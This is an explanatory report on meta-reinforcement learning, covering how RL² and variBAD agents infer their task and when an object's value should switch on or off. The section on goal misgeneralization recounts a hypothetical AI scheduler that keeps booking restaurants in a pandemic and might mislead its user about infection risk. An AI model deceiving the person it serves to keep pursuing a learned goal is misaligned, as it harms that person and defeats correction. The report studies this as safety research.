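# Task inference and context-dependent value in meta-reinforcement-learning agents

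## Agents that work out their task from experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most agents learn a single task, such as one video game. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one agent on many tasks, usually without telling it which one it faces, so that the trained agent can infer its task from experience and adapt within a few attempts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot chef. Kitchens differ in layout and in where pots and spices are kept. A robot that learned each kitchen from scratch would take too long and might do damage while it was still acting at random. Practice in many kitchens could teach it a general routine for learning a new one.

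An object that earns reward in one task may be useless in the next. Does training on many tasks lead an agent to pursue the object only where it earns reward, or to pursue it everywhere because doing so usually worked?

### Reward, value and a shield

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small game that is enough to introduce the vocabulary. An agent moves around a grid, earning one point for each apple it collects and losing one for each collision with the monsters that chase it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield both disappear.

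At every step the agent observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over random outcomes. A value function gives the agent's expected return from each state onward.

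The shield's reward is always zero, but its value changes with the situation, even though the reward function stays the same. Suppose that a monster, left alive, would hit the agent three more times before the game ends. Holding a shield then raises the expected return by about three points (ignoring the discount), so the agent should fetch it before going for an apple worth one point. Once the last monster is gone, the shield adds nothing to the expected return.

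Philosophers drew a similar distinction earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Writers on AI more often contrast terminal value with instrumental value, which a thing has because it leads to something else. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, makes the contrast precise with a toy decision-maker that has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a table of probabilities linking actions to outcomes. It picks the action with the highest expected utility. In his example, a sister has pneumonia and survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Her survival scores 1 and her death 0, so the decision-maker gives her the penicillin. The utility function includes only the sister's life, so the penicillin's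 value comes entirely from the probabilities. If the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the penicillin would lose that value without any change to the utility function.

On this account, instrumental value should disappear automatically as soon as the facts change. But Yudkowsky notes that recomputing every consequence takes a lot of computation, so a planner stores intermediate conclusions such as "get the car keys" and has to discard them when they no longer help reach the goal. A person who hears on the radio that the shop has no chocolate left takes the keys back out of his pocket. It is much less obvious that a neural network will do the equivalent. Many reinforcement-learning agents do no explicit planning when they act. Their weights hold a policy that earned reward during training, and that policy may include a habit of collecting shields that has no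 connection to monsters.

### Training on many tasks

In meta-RL, a task is one environment with fixed rules and a fixed reward function. The designers choose a task distribution, which is a set of tasks and how often each one occurs. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that the tasks in a set normally share their states and actions but differ in their dynamics (how the world responds to an action) or their reward function. Their example is a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies, which changes the right way to take a bend but not the goal. Beck and colleagues give an example in which the reward varies. The agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal somewhere on the rim.

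Two 2016 papers, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues), proposed the best-known method, RL². The agent is a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and serves as its memory.

1. The training program draws a task from the distribution and clears the agent's memory.
2. The agent attempts the task, often several times. Each attempt is a trial and the whole series is an episode. Between trials the environment returns to a starting state, but the agent keeps its memory.
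3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward over the whole episode.
4. The program draws another task and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues ran 20,000 episodes for one of their simplest problems.
5. The designers freeze the weights and give the agent a new task.

Here, "trial" and "episode" have the same meanings as in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), DeepMind's paper on a large agent named AdA. Duan et al. and Beck et al. swap the two meanings.

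In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

where $M$ is a task from the distribution $p(M)$, and the sum runs over $H$ trials of $T$ steps each. Because the sum runs across trials, exploration can pay for itself. An agent in an unfamiliar maze may lose points wandering about in its first trial and recover them by walking straight to the target in every later one.

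Learning therefore happens at two speeds. The slow kind changes the weights and ends when the designers freeze them. The fast kind takes place in the network's activity, and it continues in every new task. The field calls the result in-context adaptation: behaviour changes because of what is in memory, while the weights stay fixed. (Other methods adapt differently. MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, takes gradient steps on the weights in each new task.)

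Duan and colleagues argue that this training all but forces the agent to infer its task. If different tasks require different strategies, an agent can get a high return across all of them only by acting on some belief about which one it is in. The ideal is a Bayes-adaptive agent, which keeps a probability for each possible task and takes the benefit of learning more into account when it chooses an action. An RL² network has no built-in means of computing those probabilities, so anything it uses in their place is learned in training.

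### Why the agent gets to see its reward

In the textbook set-up, the training algorithm receives the reward, and the policy chooses actions from the state alone. In RL², Duan and colleagues also feed the previous action and reward into the network, so its input at step $t$ is $(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, where $s_t$ is the current state. They also add a flag to this input that marks the end of each attempt.

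The agent needs reward as an input because the reward function may be part of what it does not know. When two tasks look the same, respond to actions in the same way, and differ only in their rewards, the agent can tell them apart only by the rewards it receives. Wang and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses between arms, like those of slot machines, that give rewards at different unknown rates. When they removed only the reward input, the agent performed at chance on every bandit task.

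During training, the reward changes the network's weights and also provides information about the current task. After the weights are frozen, it only provides information. If an agent then picks up a shield and receives no reward, it can change its behavior in response only if training has already taught the network to use that information.

### Value gating, and three questions about it

This report uses "value gating", which is not a standard term, to mean that an agent pursues something only in certain tasks, based on which task it is told or infers it is in. An agent with a gated value for shields collects them when monsters are present and ignores them otherwise. An agent with a fixed value for shields collects them in every task, whether or not they are useful there.

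Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that would fit the training of an agent that has nearly always had monsters around it, from preferring shields over apples only when monsters are present to preferring them always. Agents at either end behave alike while monsters are present, so telling them apart requires removing the monsters. Even then, an agent that hoards shields on a safe grid may have a fixed value for shields, or it may value them only when monsters are present but wrongly infer that there are some. More evidence about the task would correct the faulty inference but would not change a fixed value.

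Any experiment on task inference and context-dependent value needs to establish three things separately: whether the agent sees the context or must infer it; if it must infer it, whether the unknown part is the reward function or the rules of the environment; and whether a switch in context changes terminal value or only instrumental value.

On the original grid everything is visible, including the monsters, so a policy can react to what it sees without memory. Beck and colleagues similarly distinguish meta-RL from multi-task reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a true description of its task. They consider multi-task learning easier because the agent does not have to explore to collect data or learn the description from it. Some agents fall between the two. AdA receives an encoding of its goal, but some of the rules governing how objects combine and transform may be hidden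 from it.

Two variations on the shield game separate inferring what the world is like from inferring what is worth pursuing. In the first, the grid is dark and only some tasks contain monsters. The agent has to find out, perhaps from a collision, which kind of world it is in, but points are worth pursuing in the same way throughout. In the second, the lights are on and there are no monsters, but a shield earns a point in some tasks and nothing in others, with no visible sign of which. The agent therefore has to find out whether shields earn points. Success on the dark grid shows that an agent can revise its view of the means to its ends, but is not evidence that it can revise the ends themselves. The same caution applies to AdA whenever the goal is given and only the rules are hidden.

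The question about terminal value is the hardest of the three. On the dark grid, an agent could do everything required with one unchanging terminal value (points, say) and changing beliefs. On the grid where shields sometimes bring reward, the agent's terminal value might switch, so that it cares about shields for their own sake in some tasks and not in others. Or it might care about reward in every task and treat shields as a means to it where they bring it. Both agents could act in exactly the same way, so behaviour in the training tasks cannot show which description is correct. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour alone. Under their definition, a system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing that task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. This definition works for experiments but leaves the question about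 terminal value open.

### Why the answer matters, and how to test for it

A capable agent that applies a value outside its proper context can end up pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that received correct feedback throughout training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. The agent's competence makes the failure worse. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to follow a knowledgeable partner. When the experimenters replaced that partner with one that took a wrong route, the agent kept following and received a large negative score. Doing nothing, or moving at random, would usually have scored 0 or 1.

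Shah and colleagues also imagine an AI scheduler that learns, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book Alice's dinners with friends at restaurants. It should have learned to arrange meetings where Alice prefers them. Once the pandemic starts, it still books restaurants, and it might even mislead her about the risk of infection to keep the booking. This example is hypothetical, and they concede that they designed many of their real examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would happen otherwise.

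Testing whether an agent still values something outside the context that made it useful requires carefully chosen tasks. A held-out task is one the agent did not meet in training but that may come from the same distribution, while an out-of-distribution task is unlike anything in the training tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz reserve "generalization" for unseen tasks from the same distribution. If every training grid had monsters, a new grid with monsters in a different arrangement is merely held out, and an agent that always values shields may do as well on it as one that values them only when monsters are present. The two agents behave differently on a grid without monsters, which is out of distribution. RL² also offers the least assurance on such tasks, since Beck and colleagues warn that training on a narrow set of tasks may not produce a policy that works outside that set.

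In practice, it can be unclear whether a task counts as new. Wang and colleagues tested their agents on the training distribution and on what they call slight modifications of it. For instance, they trained agents on bandits whose arms had reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, then tested them on bandits with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Those exact probabilities never came up in training, but the problem had the same structure.

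## What theory predicts: value that depends on belief about the task

The Bayes-adaptive agent, the ideal for training on many tasks, is defined exactly, so we can derive how it would treat shields. Its behaviour falls between collecting them everywhere and collecting them only where they help. It weights a shield's value by the probability that shields help in the current task, and it updates that probability as it observes more. Ordinary training may push a neural network towards the same behaviour, but the argument for this covers only situations that come up often in training, and the most informative tests of an agent's values tend to fall outside them.

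### Adding the belief to the state

A standard reinforcement-learning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This condition fails when the agent doesn't know its task. Two agents on the same square of the dark grid should act differently if a monster has just hit one of them.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, describe the usual repair, which they trace back to Bellman in 1956 and to Duff and Barto in 2002. It treats the agent's belief as part of the state. The belief $b$ assigns a probability $b(m)$ to each task $m$, and the pair $(s, b)$, or hyper-state, again contains everything relevant from the past. The new problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its solution satisfies

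$$Q(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim b}\;\mathbb{E}_{r,s'\sim m}\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',b',a')\right]$$

$Q(s,b,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in world state $s$ with belief $b$ and acting as well as possible from then on. For each possible task $m$ and each reward $r$ and next state $s'$ it can produce, the return is $r$ plus the discounted value of the best next action, given $s'$ and the updated belief $b'$. $Q(s,b,a)$ is the average of these returns, with tasks weighted by their probabilities in $b$ and outcomes weighted by their probabilities under that task.

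The update follows Bayes' rule:

$$b'(m)=\frac{b(m)\,P(r,s'\mid s,a,m)}{\sum_{n}b(n)\,P(r,s'\mid s,a,n)}$$

Each task's probability rises or falls according to how well that task predicted what just happened, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one again.

The $b'$ inside the maximum represents the agent's updated belief, so the agent plans for what it will learn, which it would ignore if it averaged over tasks using only its present belief. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) credits Duff with the point that optimal planning must explicitly account for future changes in belief. Planning this way makes exploration worthwhile without a separate curiosity bonus. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, the optimal policy reduces its uncertainty only insofar as doing so raises the expected return in the time available.

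In the equation, no object has a value independent of the agent's belief about the task. On the dark grid, a shield saves about three points if there are monsters and nothing if there are none. If the agent gives monsters a probability of $b$, the shield is worth about $3b$ points (ignoring the time it takes to fetch), so it is worth more than a one-point apple once $b$ exceeds one third. On the lit grid, where a shield earns a point in some tasks and nothing in others, its value in points equals the probability that the current task is one where shields earn a point. "Gating" is a slightly crude word for this, since the value changes continuously with the belief and only the choice of action switches abruptly.

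The two grids correspond to two versions of the theory. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assume that the agent knows the reward function from the start, so its belief concerns only how the world responds to actions. Such an agent can learn that shields don't stop these particular monsters, but it can't represent the possibility that apples have stopped earning points. Zintgraf and colleagues include the reward function in the belief, as does *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Only this version applies when the tasks differ in what they reward.

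Even then, the agent maximises expected return in every task. A trained network that literally implemented the equation would have one terminal value and many instrumental ones. But the equation only describes which actions are best, and a network could take those actions without having those values.

### A lever that pays in one task and not the other

Suppose an agent chooses between a lever and a safe option that always pays 0.5. In task A the lever pays 1 with probability 0.8, and in task B it pays 1 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it pays nothing. The two tasks look identical. If $b$ now stands for the probability of task A, one pull has an expected payoff of

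$$0.8b+0.2(1-b)=0.2+0.6b$$

which is more than 0.5 whenever $b$ is above 0.5.

Start the agent at even odds, with two choices to make and no discounting. The easiest way to solve this is to begin at the last step and work backwards, the procedure that *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* gives for hyper-states. One win raises the probability of task A from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the next pull worth 0.68. One loss lowers the probability to 0.2 and the next pull to 0.32, so the agent would take the safe 0.5 instead. The first pull wins half the time, so trying the lever first is worth

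$$0.5+0.5\times0.68+0.5\times0.5=1.09$$

Taking the safe option first reveals nothing about the task, so the agent is still at even odds and its two choices are worth 1.00 in total. Since the first pull and the safe option have the same expected payoff, the whole advantage of 0.09 comes from what the agent learns from the pull.

The agent will give up immediate reward for information. At $b=0.45$ a single pull is worth 0.47, less than the safe option, but with two choices left it is still better to start with the lever (1.045 against 1.00). The break-even belief is 0.5 with one choice left and 0.4 with two. An agent that pulls the lever in task B may therefore be checking which task it is in, so one pull is no evidence that it values the lever regardless of context. Whether the agent stops after the lever has failed a few times matters more.

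How soon it should stop depends on where its belief started. Every loss divides the odds of A against B by four, and every win multiplies them by four, so after $k$ straight losses

$$\frac{b'}{1-b'}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1}{4^{k}}$$

An agent making a one-step choice switches to the safe option when these odds drop below one. With a prior of 0.99, the odds start at 99 to 1, and the agent switches after four straight losses. With a prior of 0.999999, it switches after ten. With a prior of exactly 1, it never switches, no matter how many times it loses.

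Wins and losses cancel, so only the surplus of losses counts against the lever. In task B, an agent that followed the one-step rule at every pull would take about seven pulls on average to give up on the lever from the first of these priors, and about seventeen from the second. Until then it would look like an agent with a fixed attachment to levers, so an experimenter who watched only five or six failures could not tell a very confident Bayesian from an agent that would pursue the lever regardless of evidence.

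So the theory predicts some carry-over of values from one task to another. If nearly every training task was an A, an agent that has just arrived in a B should pull the lever. Beck and colleagues make the related point that when little time is left for exploration, an agent can do better by using behaviour that all the tasks share than by trying to adapt.

### Why training pushes a network towards this

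Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that an RL² network trained on a distribution of tasks learns to apply Bayes' rule without being programmed to, because of a statistical property of the training data.

In the lever example, suppose the agent begins by pulling the lever in 1,000 training episodes, half in task A and half in task B. It wins on that first pull in about 400 of the A episodes and 100 of the B episodes. The network receives no task label, so after the win its input is the same in all 500 of these episodes. Of the 500, 80 per cent are A episodes, which matches the probability of task A that Bayes' rule gives after one win. If the agent pulls again, it wins in about 320 of the 400 A episodes and 20 of the 100 B episodes, or 340 of the 500. A network that just learns how often a second win follows a first will therefore arrive at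 the Bayesian answer, 0.68, without calculating the probability of either task.

Likewise, among training episodes that share any given history, each task appears in proportion to its probability given that history. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule. A loss function that rewards accurate prediction then moves the network's output towards the average over those episodes, which is the Bayesian prediction. They call the result amortised inference, meaning that the work of working out what the evidence implies is done during training, and afterwards the network produces the answer in a single pass with its weights fixed.

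To do this, the network's memory has to keep all the information from past observations that helps predict future ones, but it doesn't have to store every observation. With the lever, the number of wins minus the number of losses is enough, so a win followed by a loss can leave the memory in the same state as a loss followed by a win. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues describe the ideal memory as a machine that moves from one summary to the next as observations come in. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the machine's states are counts of heads and tails, and the researchers report that a small trained network's memory looked very similar to this machine.

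Choosing actions is harder than predicting. A predictor can compare its guesses with what happened, but no one can show the agent the best action for its state of knowledge, because finding that action is the problem. Ortega and colleagues therefore combine the filtering argument with gradual improvement of the policy. In their template, the network outputs an estimated value $q_t(a)$ for each available action, and training reduces the squared error

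$$\left(r_t+q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})-q_t(a_t)\right)^2$$

The first two terms are the reward just received and the network's own estimate of the reward that will follow, and the algorithm holds both constant during the update. The agent starts by choosing almost randomly and slowly shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. These estimates average over the hidden tasks that are consistent with the history. If training converges, they are the $Q$ values of the Bayes-adaptive equation, with the belief replaced by the contents of memory.

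The kind of feedback used in training affects which strategy the network learns. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to imitate experts who know the task. The experts pull the lever in A and take the safe option in B. An imitator that can't see the task and considers A and B equally likely learns to pull the lever half of the time. This is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a task at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that task were the true one. Over the two choices in the example, it earns about 1.03, against 1.09 for the Bayes-optimal agent, because it never pulls the lever to gain information. Its pursuit of the lever is also closer to a real gate, since at each choice it acts on one task and ignores the other.

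The argument describes the agent's behaviour but leaves open how the network produces it. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) write in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that a network that minimises its loss behaves indistinguishably from a Bayesian one, and that it might compute beliefs internally but in general doesn't have to. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks to check whether they do. Training also doesn't reward a complete belief because, as Beck and colleagues point out, the agent needs to detect only the differences between tasks that change the best policy. If shields are worth collecting in every training task, but for different reasons, a network can do perfectly well without working out which reason applies. It would then have no basis to stop collecting them in a task where none of those reasons applies.

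Designers can also produce this effect unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent with limited memory, learning continuously from a single stream of data, keeps returning to the same internal states. Each return in effect begins a new episode, with the hidden condition of the world at that moment as the task. The agent may then learn to infer its circumstances even though no one set up a distribution of tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem for AI safety because designers cannot easily control what such an agent learns to infer.

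### Explicit beliefs and implicit ones

The Bayes-adaptive equation can be solved exactly only for the smallest problems. Zintgraf and colleagues give three reasons: the designer typically doesn't know how to parameterise the reward function or the dynamics, updating the belief often takes too much computation, and even with a correct belief there are too many possible future beliefs to plan through. Their method, variBAD (variational Bayes-Adaptive Deep RL), learns an approximate belief and passes it to the policy.

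It has an encoder, a decoder and a policy. The encoder is a recurrent network that takes the states, actions and rewards so far and produces a mean and a spread for $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the task. A wide spread means high uncertainty about the task. The decoder uses a value of $z$ to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including the part that hasn't happened yet. The policy receives the current state together with the mean and spread, so it can behave differently when the task is uncertain.

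The encoder and decoder learn by maximising, at each step $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_t}\left[\log p(\tau\mid z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the full record of states and rewards, $q_t$ is the encoder's belief after step $t$, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term favours beliefs that predict the episode well. The second penalises changes in belief that are larger than the new evidence justifies. The decoder must predict the future as well as the past, so the encoder has to infer things about places the agent hasn't visited.

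Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually didn't need to train the encoder on the policy's reward signal. In their experiments, the encoder therefore learns to form beliefs only through prediction, and the policy learns separately how to use them. They discard the decoder after training.

One variBAD demonstration uses a grid of 25 squares with a hidden goal. The agent loses 0.1 for each step on an ordinary square and gains 1 for each step on the goal. The decoder predicts rewards, so its output shows which squares are promising according to the agent's belief. The predicted chance of reward fell to zero on the squares the agent had already tried, and the agent searched the others. When it reached the goal, the spread of the belief shrank almost to zero. The hidden part of this task is the location of the reward, and variBAD comes close to the switching of value that the theory describes,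 because a square is worth visiting only as long as the goal might be there.

Without the decoder and its training objective, variBAD reduces to RL², as Zintgraf and colleagues note. An RL² network receives the same information, but its memory learns only from reward, and no part of it is reserved for a belief about the task. The two can still behave alike. Of five methods compared on simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed, or walk with an unknown build, only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first trial. RL² did worse than variBAD on one of the running tasks, and it learned more slowly and less stably.

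A researcher studying values can read variBAD's reward predictions from its decoder. If the agent walks to a square where the decoder predicts little or no reward, the fault lies in how the policy uses the belief, but if the decoder wrongly predicts reward there, the fault lies in the inference. With RL², the researcher has to reconstruct the belief from behaviour or network activity, so it is much harder to distinguish an agent that has inferred the wrong task from one with a fixed habit.

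### Where the prediction gives out

Ortega and colleagues assume that training reaches the minimum of its objective, which they call a very strong assumption, and that the network can represent the solution. Even then, they claim a match with the Bayesian answer only for the most probable histories. If the network receives an observation while in a memory state that never occurred with that observation in training, the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalise. This is a particular risk in episodes longer than those in training.

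The lever gives a sense of scale. Suppose that 99 per cent of the training tasks are A. If the agent pulls the lever four times at the start, it loses all four about once in 176 episodes. At that point the fifth pull is worth 0.37, and a Bayes-optimal agent with one choice left takes the safe 0.5. An agent that pulls regardless gives up 0.13 there. Averaged over all episodes, this mistake costs less than a thousandth of a point. Reinforcement learning is a noisy process and may never correct an error that small. A network can therefore score within a hair of the optimum and still keep pulling a lever that has clearly stopped paying. (Training for the worst task instead of the average one would make the same error expensive.)

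With a prior of 0.999999 the problem is worse. The ten losses that should change the agent's belief about the task occur about once in 4.8 million episodes, and nearly half of those cases happen by chance in task A. In a run of 20,000 episodes, like the one by Wang and colleagues, there is a 98 per cent chance that task B never appears. The network is then trained on exactly the data it would have had if the designers had left B out.

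A task that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Duan and colleagues describe the training distribution as the prior that the designers want to distill into the agent, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* states that optimal actions are optimal with respect to the agent's prior. A perfect Bayesian may therefore pursue something useless forever if that thing is rewarded in every task it considers possible. The agent that went on following a misleading partner is at least consistent with this, if its training had left no room for an unreliable guide. Theory thus gives no general assurance that values will switch off outside their proper context, only that they will do so in contexts that training included, provided the agent has evidence of which one it is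 in.

Another problem is that the belief update is undefined when something happens that no task in the prior allows. Suppose the safe option suddenly gives a reward of 0.3. That reward is impossible under both A and B, so the update divides zero by zero. A real network will still produce an action, but the theory doesn't predict which one.

Networks with the same training may still behave differently. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider several policies trained on the same problems from different random starting weights. The policies perform about equally well on familiar inputs, since all of them approach the same optimum, but they diverge on unfamiliar ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues use this disagreement as a signal that a situation is new. The result also complicates inferring an agent's values from its training. If two copies with the same task distribution and score can act differently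 when a lever begins to behave strangely, then the distribution and the score don't determine what either copy will pursue there.

Although variBAD represents its belief explicitly, Zintgraf and colleagues expect two problems on tasks outside its training distribution: the inference will be wrong, and the policy will not be able to interpret a belief unlike those it trained on. The second problem could make the agent fail even if its inference were perfect. They suggest running the decoder after training as well, because unusually poor predictions might indicate that a task is outside the training distribution and the agent needs further training.

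## Behaviour in bandits and small mazes

If an agent's values depend on its task, then with its weights frozen it should pursue an arm, place or object in tasks where doing so yields reward and stop pursuing it in tasks where it doesn't. The first results that bear on this behavioural test of value gating come from the two 2016 papers that introduced RL², although neither team set out to study values. Duan and colleagues asked whether a trained network could match hand-designed algorithms, and Wang and colleagues asked whether it could exploit structure shared by its training tasks. Their agents mostly passed the test within the families of tasks they were trained on, but that training made the test easy.

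### Bandits and random tables

Duan and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 256 units using trust region policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each arm of their bandits gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise gave no reward. The hidden part of the task was therefore the reward function.

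Duan and colleagues compared RL² with several established strategies. The Gittins index scores each arm separately, including the value of the information gained by pulling it. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal when play goes on forever and later rewards count for less, though the researchers had to approximate the index. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms the agent has seldom pulled. The Gittins and Thompson-sampling strategies were given the true distribution of reward probabilities, which RL² had to learn through training. The scores are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 new bandits.

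| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

These scores are evidence of switching. An agent that always favoured the same arm would earn about 50 in 100 pulls, because that arm is as likely to be bad as good. To earn 83.5, the agent has to settle on different arms in different bandits.

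RL² fell behind in the hardest setting, where its score covered only 88 per cent of the gap between random play and the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it reached the Gittins score. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. The theoretical match with a Bayes-optimal agent assumes that training converges, which it evidently had not done here.

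In a second set of tasks, the agent had to learn both the transition probabilities and the rewards. Each task was a random world of ten states and five actions, with its own table of transition probabilities and average rewards, and a trial lasted ten steps. With ten trials per world, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of six designed algorithms. With 100 trials it earned 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best designed algorithm. Duan and colleagues attribute the early advantage to RL² exploiting sooner, when there is too little time to learn the whole table. A high score in these worlds again requires different behaviour in different tasks. But the agent may abandon an action because it no longer leads to a good state or because that state is no longer good, and the total reward is the same in both cases.

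### Finding the target again

Duan and colleagues also placed an agent in randomly generated mazes, which it saw only through small colour images. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a red target and lost 0.04 for every step. The layout and the target's position were hidden, and both stayed fixed for the two trials of each episode.

In new five-by-five mazes, the size used in training, successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first trial and 39.1 in the second, a reduction of about a quarter. In nine-by-nine mazes, larger than any in training, the average fell by about a sixth, from 180.1 steps to 151.8. Duan and colleagues also found that the second run was no longer than the first in 91.7 per cent of small mazes and 71.4 per cent of large ones. An agent with no memory would manage at least 50 per cent by chance, so the figure for large mazes is less impressive than it looks. The results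 come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the network's initial weights. Even this agent sometimes lost track of the target and searched for it again.

Wang and colleagues discuss a cleaner experiment by Mirowski and colleagues in an I-shaped maze. The layout never changed, but the goal moved between four alcoves from one episode to the next. The agent took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time in an episode and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such improvement. The trained agent also continually estimated its future reward, and once it had found the goal, this estimate rose well before the goal came back into view. So both the agent's route and the estimated value of an alcove changed between episodes.

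In both mazes the agent pursued a place in one task and ignored it in another, but its goal was always to reach the red target. The target's position is formally part of the reward function, yet an agent that valued red blocks in every context would do well. The mazes are therefore closer to the dark grid, where the agent must find out how to get something it already values, than to the lit one, where it must find out whether shields are worth having.

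### Linked arms, and an arm worth pulling once

Wang and colleagues first tested their network on two independent arms. After training on episodes of 100 pulls each, it lost less reward than Thompson sampling or UCB, though more than the Gittins strategy. They report results from the best five of 100 training configurations. They then linked the arms so that the two reward probabilities summed to one, which made a failure on the left arm evidence for a higher reward probability on the right.

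Agents trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins strategy on new linked bandits, and better than agents trained on independent arms. On independent arms, however, their training hurt their performance. For example, an agent might start with the worse of two independent arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. In a linked bandit, an arm that gives a reward more than half the time must be the better one. An agent that relies on this has good reason to stay with the first arm, and loses an average of 0.3 points per pull by doing so. Its mistake would be a false belief about the other arm, though an observer might take it for an attachment to the first.

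The difficulty of the training bandits also affected how well agents generalised. Agents trained on reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 matched or slightly outperformed agents trained on the hardest pairs, 0.4 and 0.6, when both were tested on those hardest pairs. Agents trained only on the hardest pairs transferred poorly to easier ones.

The clearest demonstration of gating used eleven arms. In each episode, one of the first ten was chosen at random as the target and gave 5 points, while the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1 point, but its reward identified the target. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant that the target was the second arm. The agent had five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives an average immediate reward of only 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any other arm. It is still much the best first choice over the whole episode. Pulling it once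 and then pulling the target four times earns 20.55 points on average, while searching through the first ten arms and staying with the target once found earns about 11.

The trained agent learned this strategy. It pulled the eleventh arm once, then pulled the target for the rest of the episode. Only the reward function was hidden in these tasks, and the agent pursued the second arm in one task and ignored it in the next. A researcher who saw only the first pull of each episode would see the agent always choose the arm with the lowest average payout, which looks like a fixed preference. The remaining four pulls show that the agent chose that arm only for its information.

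In another experiment, the better of two linked arms changed rarely in some episodes and often in others, with no signal of which kind of episode it was. The agent lost less reward than three standard learning rules. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to its choices. The fit showed that the agent gave more weight to recent results in the fast-changing episodes, so it had inferred how quickly to give up on an arm as well as which arm to prefer.

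### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based choice. A model-free learner stores how much reward has followed each action and repeats the actions that were well rewarded. A model-based learner predicts which state each action leads to and chooses by the value of that state. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the agent picks one of two actions. The first leads to state X with probability 0.75 and otherwise to state Y, and the second does the reverse. One state gives 1 point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better state is redrawn for each episode of ten trials, but the transition probabilities stay the same, so only the reward function is hidden from the agent.

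Trials in which an action has its less common result help distinguish task inference from simple model-free learning. Suppose the agent takes the second action, lands in X by chance and receives a point. A simple model-free learner would repeat the second action because it was just rewarded. But the point is evidence that X is the better state, and the first action leads there more often. By Bayes' rule, the odds that X is better are now nine to one, so the expected reward is 0.66 for the first action and 0.34 for the second.

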